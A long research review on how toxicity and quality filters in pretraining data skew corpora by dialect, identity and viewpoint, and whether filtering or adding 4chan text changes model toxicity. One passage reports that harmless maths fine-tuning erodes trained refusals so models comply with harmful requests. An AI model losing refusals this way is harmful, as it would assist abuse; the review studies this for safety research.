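A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. A labeller who sees only the comment often can't tell who is speaking to whom, which matters for slurs that a group has reclaimed. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* points out that the reclaimed form of the best-known anti-Black slur is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A labeller who doesn't know the speaker's race may mark both uses as abuse, and the classifier then learns to treat the word as abusive. It can also learn to associate abuse with the spellings and grammar that often appear near the word, so a harmless sentence in the same dialect gets a higher toxicity score.

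*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work by Maarten Sap and others showing that hate speech classifiers reproduce their annotators' stereotypes. It also cites evidence that classifiers misread slurs reclaimed by queer speakers and do worst on text by the communities they are supposed to protect. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two 2021 studies that found that removing toxic text from training data marginalizes minority dialects and mentions of minority groups.

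The annotators' politics can matter too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a later study by Sap's group, which found that Perspective's scores match the attitudes of conservative white female annotators, who tend to find African American dialects more toxic.

The bias in quality classifiers comes from the text chosen as examples of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Larger schools, and schools in richer, better educated or more urban areas, had higher average scores. Each effect is small. Average scores were about one point higher in areas with 17 percentage points more college graduates, and also in areas where homes cost twice as much. Together, the measured factors explain 14% of the variation in scores between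 schools.

Subject and style matter more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. Forum posts are usually short and full of "I" and "you", so they would lose points for both reasons in any dialect.

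*AboutMe* studies website owners instead of students, using the "About" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who runs each one. It then applies ten filters to a page from each site. Quality classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news correspondents' pages, while several classifiers gave low scores to those of home inspectors and estate agents. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower overall.

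Nearly every filter removed a larger share of organizations' pages than of individuals'. The researchers had expected companies to do better because they have editors and marketing staff. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Being an amateur is therefore not a disadvantage in itself. A blog written in paragraphs passes rules that a short product page and many forum threads fail.

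### People whom the text mentions

A filter can also remove text about a group, regardless of who wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched samples of Common Crawl for the names of people listed in Wikidata, an open database. They then applied seven filters to the text around those names. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from former colonies and for some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

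| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as good examples | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, WebText as good examples | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

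Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the word list and the Jigsaw-trained classifier. The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, and far more text overall, so using both kinds of filter could increase women's share of the people mentioned in a corpus. The figures also cover only people notable enough for Wikidata, so they are weak evidence of how filters treat text about ordinary people.

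Stranisci and colleagues (2026) audited 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages are shares of text that had already failed some filter, so they don't measure how often text about either group is removed. A separate list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5% against 5.7%), because it contains no vocabulary related to them.

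### Religious and political views

Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage use the same words, so writing about gay or transgender people isn't in itself a viewpoint. To find out whether a filter removes one side of an argument, researchers would need to label documents by position and compare the corpus before and after filtering.

The closest evidence on religion is in *AboutMe*. If a curator kept only the 10% of pages that a common English detector scores highest, 32% of the pages from self-described Christians and 31% of those from Catholics would remain. Gopher's rules removed only 16% of atheists' pages. The likely reason is that people who describe themselves in these terms on their own websites tend to write continuous English prose, which has little to do with their beliefs. Most forum users have no such website, so these results don't cover them. Other filters can still remove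 religious text, as C4's word list did when it removed some pages about religion along with the pornography.

The evidence on politics is indirect and mixed. Gururangan and colleagues found that student newspapers scored about one point lower for every ten additional percentage points of the county's 2016 vote that went to Trump. They consider wealth and geography a more plausible explanation of students' writing than their parents' politics. Republican counties are also more rural, and once the analysis included vote share, the separate effect of rural location was no longer statistically significant.

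Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from several finished corpora. Around 5% of pretraining documents had a recognizable political leaning, and more of these leaned left than right in every corpus.

| Corpus | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning document |
|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.55 |
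| RefinedWeb | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining text for Olmo 3) | 1.66 |

Ceron and colleagues describe The Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of the four corpora they compare, yet these two lean furthest left. If filters mainly removed right-wing text, the more heavily filtered corpora should lean further left. However, the corpora have different sources, and nobody classified the same text before and after filtering. Their political balance may come from who writes on the web, or from which sites curators add. The researchers conclude that curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political leaning.

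Toxicity filters may remove somewhat more right-wing than left-wing text. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) reports that right-leaning election posts were more often toxic than left-leaning ones on most issues, with one of the largest gaps on immigration. If web pages follow the same pattern, this imbalance will occur even with a filter that doesn't select for political views.

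The effect on the overall balance could be small. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of posts from each side, and a filter removes 18% of one side's posts and 12% of the other's. The remaining posts split about 48 to 52. The shift could be much larger if the filter drops whole threads, as in the example of the 40-post pages, or for an opinion whose supporters nearly always express it abusively.

Quality classifiers also let through some views that many curators would want to remove. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference in scores. The classifier had learned to recognize the style of news, which false news shares, and it gave 0.93 out of 1 to an article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people.

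### Far-right views and the boards' own slang

There appears to be no published count of how much far-right text any filter removes, or of how much imageboard slang survives. The closest is Nikolaev and Mattheis's estimate that one in 2,000 documents in Dolma is extremist or hateful. Dolma's builders had already removed toxic sentences, so some extremist writing gets through. But without a count from the unfiltered text, nobody can say whether the filter removed most of the extremist writing or hardly any.

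Stranisci and colleagues also ran MD-Judge, a guardrail model that checks text for harmful content, on 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. It flagged 2,948 of them, or about 1%, as toxic or demeaning. Human annotators would have kept most of the text that guardrails flagged, so not all of these sentences are hateful. Still, the researchers conclude that filters often miss explicit hate speech while reacting strongly to listed words.

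This suggests that filtering a board like /pol/ would remove threads with open slurs but could leave posts that use the board's substitutes for slurs. The remaining text would contain fewer slurs but not necessarily fewer of the beliefs behind them. Filtering would also remove the harmless posts in the deleted threads, including those arguing against the racists.

The archive of /pol/ posts and most of the filters are public, so researchers could test at little expense which viewpoints and slang the filters remove. They would label a sample of posts by viewpoint and use of slang, run each filter on the sample, and count how many posts of each kind remain. Labeling would be the hardest step, since irony and in-jokes make many posts difficult to classify.

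### Is some of this loss intended?

A curator could reasonably reply that a filter is supposed to remove hate speech and pornography, and that if these are more common in some kinds of writing, removing more of that writing doesn't mean the filter is faulty. Nobody is obliged to keep neo-Nazi propaganda for the sake of balance. Ceron and colleagues, who documented the leftward skew, don't argue for giving all opinions equal room either, because that could include defences of Nazism.

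The case for filtering has some support even for dialect. The AAL speakers who read C4 documents for Deas and colleagues judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in the filtered version inappropriate for a language model to write, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version without the word list, so the list removed some harmful caricatures. The annotators agreed little with one another on either question, so the percentages are rough. More AAL in the training data could also mean more mockery of it, or more private text that people never agreed to share. *AboutMe* likewise notes that some writers would prefer that models not learn from their work.

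These filters are bad at distinguishing the text they are meant to remove from other text. For the 2026 audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and a sentence can look harmless when the page around it isn't. But even a much lower figure would mean that the filters discard a lot of text for little benefit.

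Filtering reduces the amount of non-toxic discussion of sensitive topics, such as prejudice and mental health, but increases its share of the data. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found that such discussion made up 3.44% of Common Crawl, 6.81% of C4 and 10.63% of FineWeb. The share rises because the filters remove an even larger proportion of spam and fragments, but C4 keeps only about one token in nine, so the total amount is smaller. According to the paper, keyword filters in particular remove valuable context.

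A model should also understand more kinds of language than it writes. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Those users still need a chatbot to understand them when they write in AAL, and it can't learn that from text that a filter has removed. A model also needs to understand hateful language in court records. *Pile of Law* (2022), which introduced a collection of legal documents, found that racist words often appear in judgments because the court is stating the facts of a case. The collection was left unfiltered so that other researchers could use it to develop filters that take context into account.

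## Does dropping toxic text make a model less toxic?

Dropping toxic text makes a base model less toxic, in the sense that a classifier flags fewer of the passages it writes. This happened at nearly every cutoff tested in two pretraining studies, published in 2021 and 2023. In both, the filtered models also became worse at recognising toxic text, and the 2021 models became worse at predicting harmless text by and about minorities. Neither study removed imageboard posts in particular, and neither turned its models into assistants, so the results don't show how filtering affects how politely a finished chatbot behaves.

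### How to score a model's toxicity

Both studies use the test from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model receives the first half and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which Perspective scores. The main result is the toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

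GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. The second figure is high partly because the model gets 25 tries. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce it, since 1 − 0.974^25 is about 0.48. Prompts differ in risk, so the real average is higher than 2.6%, but the 48% does not mean that about half of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic.

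Gehman and colleagues then looked for the source of the toxicity in the training text. Perspective scored 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set at 0.5 or above, twice the share in an open replica of that set, although OpenAI had blocked links from some offensive Reddit communities. Users had shared at least 63,000 of the training set's documents in communities that Reddit has banned or quarantined. These documents are the linked web pages, mostly news and blogs, not the forum threads.

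One experiment tested whether the text matters by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23% when the documents were non-toxic, and rose to 77% when they were toxic. Because this was continued pretraining, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered the text from the start.

### Pretraining on filtered text

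In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by pretraining models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three versions of it with every document above a Perspective cutoff removed. The last three columns give the toxicity probability.

| Training text | Documents left | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
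| All of C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Even the strictest filter, which discarded nearly four documents in five, left a model that wrote something toxic for 41% of toxic prompts.

These cutoffs are very low. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, because the word list had already removed many rude pages. The mildest of the three filters still removed 15%, so nearly all the text it removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the 0.6%.

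A comparison with GPT-2 suggests that the share of clearly toxic documents in the training data doesn't alone determine how toxic a model's output is. That share is about seven times as high in GPT-2's training set as in C4. Without a prompt, GPT-2 was about twice as likely as the C4 model to write something toxic (33% against 16%), but given non-toxic prompts, the two were close (48% against 44%). This is weak evidence, because the models also differ in size and in many other ways.

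Filtering the training text was also less effective than checking the output. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose the least toxic. That lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest training filter. Using both methods lowered it to 1%.

### What the filtered models predict badly

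Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts a kind of text. It is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Welbl and colleagues report the closely related loss, which converts to the following perplexities on held-out C4 documents.

| Model | Least toxic documents | Most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, all of C4 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
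| 1.4 billion parameters, scores up to 0.05 | 11.8 | 33.8 |
| 417 million parameters, all of C4 | 12.8 | 18.4 |

Overall, the strictest filter worsened the model's text prediction about as much as shrinking the model by two thirds did. But the filtered model predicted clean text better than the smaller model and toxic text far worse.

The filtered model also got worse at predicting text that isn't toxic. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. They also worsened more for tweets in African American Language (AAL) than for tweets in White-aligned English, widening a gap that existed before filtering.

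The filters' dialect bias carries over to the model. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, which tested four ways of making a finished GPT-2 less toxic: further training on non-toxic comments, two methods that steer the model as it generates text, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. One steering method doubled perplexity on harmless White-aligned tweets and quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. The other, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on AAL to perplexity on White-aligned English from about three to almost 400.

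Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's, and they also rated the detoxified ones lower when the prompt was in AAL, especially for staying on topic. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments used in all four methods, because labellers had too often marked AAL as abuse. Many abusive comments also attack minorities, so the names of minority groups come to predict abuse. None of the four methods is a pretraining filter, and the 400-fold gap comes from an extreme setting, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to filtering. The same mechanism probably applies to filters, though, since they learn from the same kind of comments.

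### Writing toxic text and recognising it

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* covers more filters than any other study of this kind. Its researchers pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age of the text, its sources, and the filters. For the toxicity runs, they used a version of C4 made without the word list and removed documents that scored above one of five Perspective cutoffs. They trained another model with an "inverse" filter, which removes the least toxic documents, and one with C4's word list.

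The researchers measured how toxic each model's writing was by having it continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sentence openings about gender, race and religion. To measure how well each model recognised toxic text, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples from three datasets of offensive or hateful text and tested it on other examples from them. Every model got the same fine-tuning, so differences should come from pretraining. The table shows average changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4, as percentages for writing and recognition.

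| What the filter removed | Text left | Toxic writing | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
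| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |

The strictest filter roughly halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, from 41.8% to 19.8%. Removing only the most toxic 2% of the text had no measurable effect. 4chan's own pages make up far less than 2% of C4, so a filter that dropped only a few notorious sites would probably not change these scores either. The large reductions came from removing a quarter or more of the corpus, and most of that text is unlike /pol/.

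The model's ability to recognize toxic text declines less, and unevenly. The strictest filter lowered scores by only one or two points on two of the datasets, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and the maximum is 100. Scores fell most on DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless statements designed to fool classifiers, from 89.0 to 82.1 on one set and from 84.2 to 75.6 on a harder one. A model that has seen little abuse can apparently still learn to spot most of it from labelled examples, but has more trouble with statements written to fool a classifier. Users of /pol/ were also trying to fool classifiers when they replaced slurs with company names.

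The same runs on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, showed a weaker pattern. With a cutoff of 0.3, toxic writing fell by 31.1% and recognition of toxic text by 2.7%. Welbl and colleagues also saw a modest drop in recognition in their most heavily filtered model.

The trade-off comes from training a model to predict the next word. To predict the next word of an insult, the model has to represent what makes it an insult, and a classifier can later use that representation. But the same training also makes the model more likely to write insults. The Guide recommends that developers prioritize recognizing toxic text during pretraining, because they have other ways to reduce toxic writing afterwards.

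### Quality filters and "Social" text

The Guide also tested the quality classifier used for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring text made the model better on average at answering questions and recognising toxic text at most cutoffs, but its own toxic writing rose by 7% to 11%.

Books partly explain why quality filtering increases toxic writing. In the Pile, they score high for quality but also contain the most profanity and sexual content of any source. A filter that removes advertisements and menus leaves a larger share of novels. Leaving out books reduced toxic writing by 6.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia increased it by 4.2%. But an inverse quality filter, which removes the highest-scoring text, also increased toxic writing, by 9.7%, so books can't fully explain the effect.

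Some of the increase may be noise. The Guide gives two sets of scores for models trained on unfiltered C4. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.9% of continuations were toxic in one set and 3.4% in the other. Relative to the higher figure, quality filtering raised toxic writing by only about 3% to 6%. It is safer to conclude that quality filters don't reduce toxicity than that they make it much worse.

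Another of the Guide's runs resembles a direct test of removing forum text. The Guide pretrained a model on the Pile without a group of sources labelled "Social", which made up 1.2% of the dataset. Toxic writing changed by +0.4% and recognition by +0.1%, both well within the noise.

The group has six sources: support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, speeches from the European Parliament, emails from the energy company Enron, discussions on the technology site Hacker News, film subtitles, and YouTube subtitles. Only the Ubuntu chats and Hacker News resemble a forum. Both are mostly technical, and Hacker News has moderators and votes. Parliamentarians and Enron's staff spoke or wrote under their own names. The Pile's builders had also left out some candidate sources because they were too toxic or explicit, so the text most like /pol/ was never in the dataset. The result shows that removing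 a small amount of mostly civil conversation has little effect on toxicity, as one would expect.

### Is the toxicity responsible, or the missing text?

A strict toxicity filter also leaves less text. The Guide's models all trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller corpora trained on each document more often. The obvious control would have been to remove the same amount of text at random, but the Guide has no such run.

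Still, the loss of data doesn't explain the main effects well. The strictest quality filter removed 54% of C4, more than any toxicity filter, yet the model became slightly better at recognising toxicity and slightly more toxic. The perplexities from Welbl and colleagues also support this, since the filtered model did worse mainly on toxic text. The cause of the decline in question answering is less clear. The Guide says it may be the smaller amount of data, but question answering improved with the inverse filter, which also shrank the corpus. That improvement comes from only one run, with an average gain of 1.7.

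An experiment in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) avoids the problem by swapping documents instead of deleting them. Near the end of a small OLMo model's pretraining, the experiment replaced some of the planned documents with Reddit text that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Most sentences in this text were mild. Only 34 million of the run's 4 billion tokens, under 1%, were in sentences that the classifier rated as definitely toxic.

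The model became significantly more toxic and better at recognising toxicity. Recognition did not improve when the researchers added only the non-toxic Reddit sentences, so familiarity with Reddit's style did not cause the improvement. They repeated each run three times with different data, which neither of the larger studies did. In a smaller series, recognition kept improving as they increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. This is strong evidence that toxic text itself causes the trade-off, though the text came at the end of training, where it has the most influence. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* also found that a base model's toxicity rises with the share of 4chan text in its pretraining, but argued that such a model is easier to detoxify later.

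### One classifier as filter and judge

Both sets of pretraining runs used Perspective to choose which text to remove and then to score what the models wrote. Such a filter teaches a model to avoid whatever Perspective rates as toxic, including harmless uses of words like "gay", so the score can fall further than the real abuse does.

Welbl and colleagues checked this with human raters, who on average agreed with Perspective about which models were more toxic, so the improvement is real. For prompts taken from tweets, the strictest filter lowered the average human toxicity rating from about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to between 0.02 and 0.04. But Perspective's scores for individual outputs became much less reliable after strong detoxification. Most continuations it rated above 0.75 were false alarms, and 30.2% of the strictest model's flagged outputs contained the word "gay". Perspective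 also rated the filtered model as more toxic after AAL prompts than after White-aligned ones, while the human raters found no clear difference.

C4's word list provides another check, because it removes pages without using Perspective. It lowered toxic writing by 25.6%, compared with 35.0% for the Perspective cutoff that removed a similar amount of text. Using Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the model's writing may therefore exaggerate the benefit of filtering, but the word list's reduction was still large. The recognition tests have their own labels, so the loss of recognition can't result from using Perspective for both tasks.

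### After post-training

Both large studies used models that are small by current standards, and they measured toxicity in base models, whereas people mostly use assistants. If post-training removes most toxic writing anyway, filtering could lose its benefit and still leave models worse at recognizing toxic text.

In the swapping experiment on OLMo, fine-tuning each model on 150,000 examples of following instructions made all of them better at recognising toxicity, but the trade-off between recognising and writing it remained. This is some evidence that the trade-off at least partly survives post-training, though this post-training was light and included no preference training.

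Results from other kinds of data are less favourable to filtering. *Alignment Pretraining*, which filters writing about AI systems, reports that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappears after post-training. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators pretrained without unsafe pictures were safer than those pretrained with them, but they still produced some unsafe images even when four automated judges had approved every training picture. Fine-tuning on only safe pictures then raised the rate of unsafe images for every model. Images aren't forum posts, but the result suggests that a benefit from pretraining may not survive later training.

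In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with text and fuller post-training. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Immediately afterwards, a model pretrained on unfiltered web text and one pretrained with the full set of safety measures both complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, a harmless task known to erode refusals, and tested them again. This time, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of the requests, and one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%.

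Maini and colleagues think the filtered model never learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any. They got much better results by adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text. But the five-point difference comes from a single comparison, and their "unsafe" category includes fraud, hacking and violence as well as harassment. A model that complies with a request for malware isn't necessarily rude, so the result is little evidence about whether a model trained on cleaner text would insult anyone. It does count against the idea that cleaner text automatically gives a safer assistant.

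*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models pretrained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats lacked that knowledge, even after attempts to tamper with them. It contrasts this result with toxicity filtering, where safety-tuned models have sometimes been less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered ones, and suggests that filtering can suppress knowledge more durably than behaviour.

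That distinction fits the results on toxic writing. A model can't easily reconstruct a laboratory method from text that never mentions it, but it can write an insult without knowing any rare facts. It can learn the vocabulary from novels, news reports and comment sections, and pick up the tone from the user's prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested produced toxic text in response to toxic prompts, though models explicitly fine-tuned against toxicity produced much less. Harmless prompts mostly led to harmless replies.

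## Can toxic text in pretraining make a model easier to detoxify later?

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining gives a less toxic base model, but developers usually detoxify models after pretraining too. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by four Harvard researchers, tests whether the filtered model is still less toxic once both it and an unfiltered model are detoxified. Small models pretrained partly on 4chan posts initially wrote more toxic text than those trained without them. But when the same detoxifying method was applied to all the models, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan wrote less toxic text in most comparisons. There appears to be no published replication, and some of the gains shrink or disappear under closer comparison.

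### Post-training suppresses toxicity without erasing it

The idea builds on research into preference training, the last step of post-training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, makes a model less toxic. They traced the effect to a few neurons, small units inside the model's layers, that push it toward toxic words. DPO made these neurons less active but did not remove them, and shifting the model's internal activations was enough to override the training.

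Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, revised this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four models, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type, slightly more than half of them away from toxicity and the others toward it. DPO hardly changed the models' weights, so the revision still supports the view that the ability to write toxic text survives.

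If post-training can't remove the mechanism that produces toxic text, a developer might instead try to make the model's internal representation of toxicity clearer, so that post-training can suppress it more precisely. The 4chan experiment is based on this reasoning.

### Superposition and entanglement

At each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts, or "features", seem to correspond to directions in this space. The further the activations lie along the direction for toxicity, the more strongly the model represents the text as toxic.

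A model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call the resulting overlap superposition, and it causes side effects when someone edits the activations. If the cosine of the angle between the directions for toxicity and medicine is 0.8, moving the activations ten units away from toxicity also moves them eight units away from medicine, and the model may start to write badly about illness. If the two directions are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the edit doesn't have this side effect.

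*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* measures this overlap for one feature at a time. If v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other features j.

The dot product of two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so a feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. It is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The sign is ignored because editing a feature also changes any feature that points in the opposite direction.

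With N features in M dimensions, and N larger than M, the average entanglement can't fall below

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

For three features in two dimensions, this gives √(1/4), or 0.5, the value when the three lines are 60 degrees apart. A single feature can have a lower value if the others have higher ones. If two of the lines are 20 degrees apart and the third is at 80 degrees to both, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. A clearer direction for toxicity can therefore mean more overlap between other concepts.

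### The toy experiment

The Harvard researchers first tested whether a feature becomes less entangled when it is more common in the training data. They trained a tiny four-dimensional model on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source supplied four distinct sequences, and the researchers treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature. The lower limit for 12 features in four dimensions is √(8/44), or 0.43.

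They then varied the amount of text from one source while keeping the other two constant, and trained ten models at each setting. Features from the two common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above the limit. Features from the rare source started out more entangled, but their entanglement dropped sharply as they added more of its text, to near the average for the other two.

By analogy, a filtered corpus contains so little toxic text that the model may represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for more common concepts. Adding toxic text would then give toxicity a clearer direction. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) provides independent evidence that frequency matters. In that study, models represented factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, more clearly as directions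 when the related terms appeared together more often in pretraining.

The analogy is loose, though. The toy model has 12 features in four dimensions, while the language models in the main experiment have 1,024 dimensions, according to the paper. Even with 100,000 features, a number chosen only for illustration, the lower limit would be 0.03, so real models have much more room to keep features apart. Related concepts may overlap anyway. Toxic text also shares most of its words and grammar with other text, unlike a separate artificial source.

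### Pretraining with 4chan

For the main experiment, the researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on C4 plus posts from an archive of 4chan's /pol/ board. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in five-point steps, so the total training text grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share, with different random starting points, to reduce the effect of chance. Each run took up to 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

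Every model trained on the same amount of C4, so any harm can't be explained by a loss of clean text to make room for 4chan. General ability changed little, with average scores on eight standard benchmarks staying between 51% and 52% at every share of 4chan. The models also got steadily better at classifying toxic statements as the share rose, which is consistent with the results on filtering.

### Does the model represent toxicity more clearly?

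The researchers used probes to examine the models' activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts, from the activations alone, whether the text a model is processing is toxic. If the predictions are accurate, a single direction in the activations can capture how the model represents toxicity.

They trained a probe on each attention head, a unit that carries information between tokens. The probes used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless machine-written statements about demographic groups. The average probe was more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained without any (p = 0.0002). The improvement was small (95% confidence interval: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). But the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because steering changes only the heads with the most accurate probes. The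 statistical test compares heads inside two models, so it can't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 11 toxic tokens for the model trained with 4chan and about 6 for the model trained without it. The 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews", so its toxicity direction may partly reflect who the posters attack rather than abuse in general.

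Two studies support the link between clear directions and steering, although neither varied pretraining data. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that simple steering works when a model represents a concept along a direction closely tied to its output, and that no steering method can work if the model doesn't represent the concept at all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering succeeds more often when individual examples of a behaviour point in similar directions.

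The 4chan results only partly follow this pattern. The probe comparison uses the model with 25% 4chan, but steering worked best at 10%. Above 10%, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4-only model. Probe accuracy therefore can't fully explain how well steering works. The paper also gives no entanglement figures for these larger models, so the claim that 4chan made toxicity less entangled in them rests on the probes and the toy experiment.

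### Steering the models

Activation steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. The researchers used a version called inference-time intervention, shifting the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity at each token. They tested three strengths of this shift. They also tried prompting the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content.

The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, the set of web sentences used in the filtering studies. Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity, and the paper reports the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. To check for damage to the models' general ability, the researchers measured their loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

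| Model and method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, no detoxification | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no detoxification | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
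| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without detoxification, the 4chan model was clearly the more toxic of the two. Weak steering made it the less toxic one on both sets of prompts while barely affecting the loss. The weakly steered 4chan model also had lower toxicity scores than two baselines, MEDA and INST, which label toxic text during pretraining.

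The prompt allows the two models to be compared at exactly equal loss. It hardly changed the C4-only model's score on RealToxicityPrompts but nearly halved the 4chan model's. With the prompt, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4-only model on both tests.

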